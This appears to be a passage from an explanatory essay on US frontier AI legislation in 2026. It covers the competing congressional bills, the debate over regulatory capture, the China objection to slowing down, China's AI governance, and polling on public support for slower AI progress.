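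*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference | Limit on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | None |
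| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Only by delaying releases |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for harm to others from a model's unintended actions | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's outline, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That is longer than any estimate of the current American lead.

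Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override a veto was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful and thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

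State laws don't slow every developer at once. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't control how fast they work. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from lawmakers behind three state laws, describes the summer's AI hacking incidents as a warning shot.

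### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which occurs when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. Two months earlier, he had told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if they wanted to, since they were the frontier. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he objected to what they were asking for in return. He opposed suspending competition law "so you can form a cartel" and replacing product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause, with a government approval process.

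Some people outside the administration share this suspicion. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests the companies may just want to protect their market position and block new competitors. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

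Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies to "agree not to build it", but competition law restricts agreements between competitors to withhold a product. Without an agreement, each company would have to decide alone whether to slow down.

Amodei replied on liability that companies should face both regulation and lawsuits. In passages that Mowshowitz quoted, Amodei wrote that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from paying for harm it carelessly causes, and that states should remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas. An industry trying to shield itself would not normally ask for those terms. Liability alone is also a weak deterrent against disasters too large for a company to pay for. A company worth $500 billion that did $2 trillion of damage could pay for at most a quarter of it.

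Regulatory capture is still a real possibility. A newcomer trying to reach the frontier would face mandatory tests, evaluators and waiting periods that today's leaders did not face when they were growing. Congress could reduce the leaders' advantage by applying the rules only to the most capable models and by having people outside the companies set the thresholds. Even if the leaders benefit, the rules might reduce the danger enough to be worth adopting.

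### The China objection

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, responded with the state version of the argument. It said a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues reported. AEI pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a plan to work towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

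Alibaba's plans are good evidence that a Chinese company wants to race, but weaker evidence that China's government would refuse to restrain it, since Beijing has overruled its technology companies before. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market flotation of Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. AEI's objection is also about the United States stopping alone. Roussel and colleagues answered that a joint moratorium can serve each country's own interests if both are afraid enough of losing control of AI. But they conceded that the conditions for one currently look limited, and that the lack of ways to verify an agreement could prevent it.

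Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He would slow American companies while using export controls and tighter security to hold China back. Mowshowitz reported that Amodei supports three bills in this area, including one on chip security.

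Lifland supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but thinks slowing American companies alone is too little, and so proposes pausing first and then negotiating with China. Lifland believes researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and has put less emphasis on a deal. They therefore disagree largely about how long it will take to make AI safe, which nobody can reliably estimate.

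The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that risks on the scale Amodei describes call for more than a coalition of democracies. It recommends a United Nations process to design inspections that could work between rivals, and an international body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would have wider legitimacy than a coalition, but many more governments would have to agree before it could restrict anything.

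### What China has said and done

China has repeatedly endorsed international rules for AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government called for AI to remain under human control. It also opposed exclusive groups of countries and attempts to cut others off from the technology. A month later China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organisation for global cooperation on AI.

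China's domestic policy combines control with rapid adoption. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. These rules mostly cover content, but they show that the state can bind all its companies at once. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

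During a state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced steps with China to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help prevent an accident from turning into a conflict, and regular contact might build some trust. None of these measures limits how fast Chinese companies develop AI, and Chinese state media have described the American slowdown proposals as containment. Amodei's export controls would make that description more persuasive in Beijing, because China has objected to such restrictions since at least 2023. The controls might also give China a reason to negotiate if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections.

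### Would the public accept slower progress?

Most Americans favour caution when pollsters ask about it directly. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and SCSP asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose faster development.

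Support is lower for stopping particular kinds of work. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such a policy. Roussel and colleagues report that about 60% supported the six-month pause proposed in 2023. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans about a pause. Its question mentioned both supporters and opponents, and 51% were in favour and 25% against.

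Mentioning China seems to make people less cautious, though not enough for a majority to favor racing. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, gave American voters two options. Time reported that 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing, and so stop any country from building very powerful AI, while 23% wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible to get a decisive advantage over China.

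Support for speed was more than twice as high as in the Gallup survey, but the polls were a year apart and offered different choices, so the mention of China may not explain the whole difference. To isolate its effect, a pollster would have to ask two random groups the same question and mention China to only one of them. The cautious option in the 2024 poll assumed that the United States could restrain every other country, so the poll didn't test whether voters would accept slower progress at home if China kept going.
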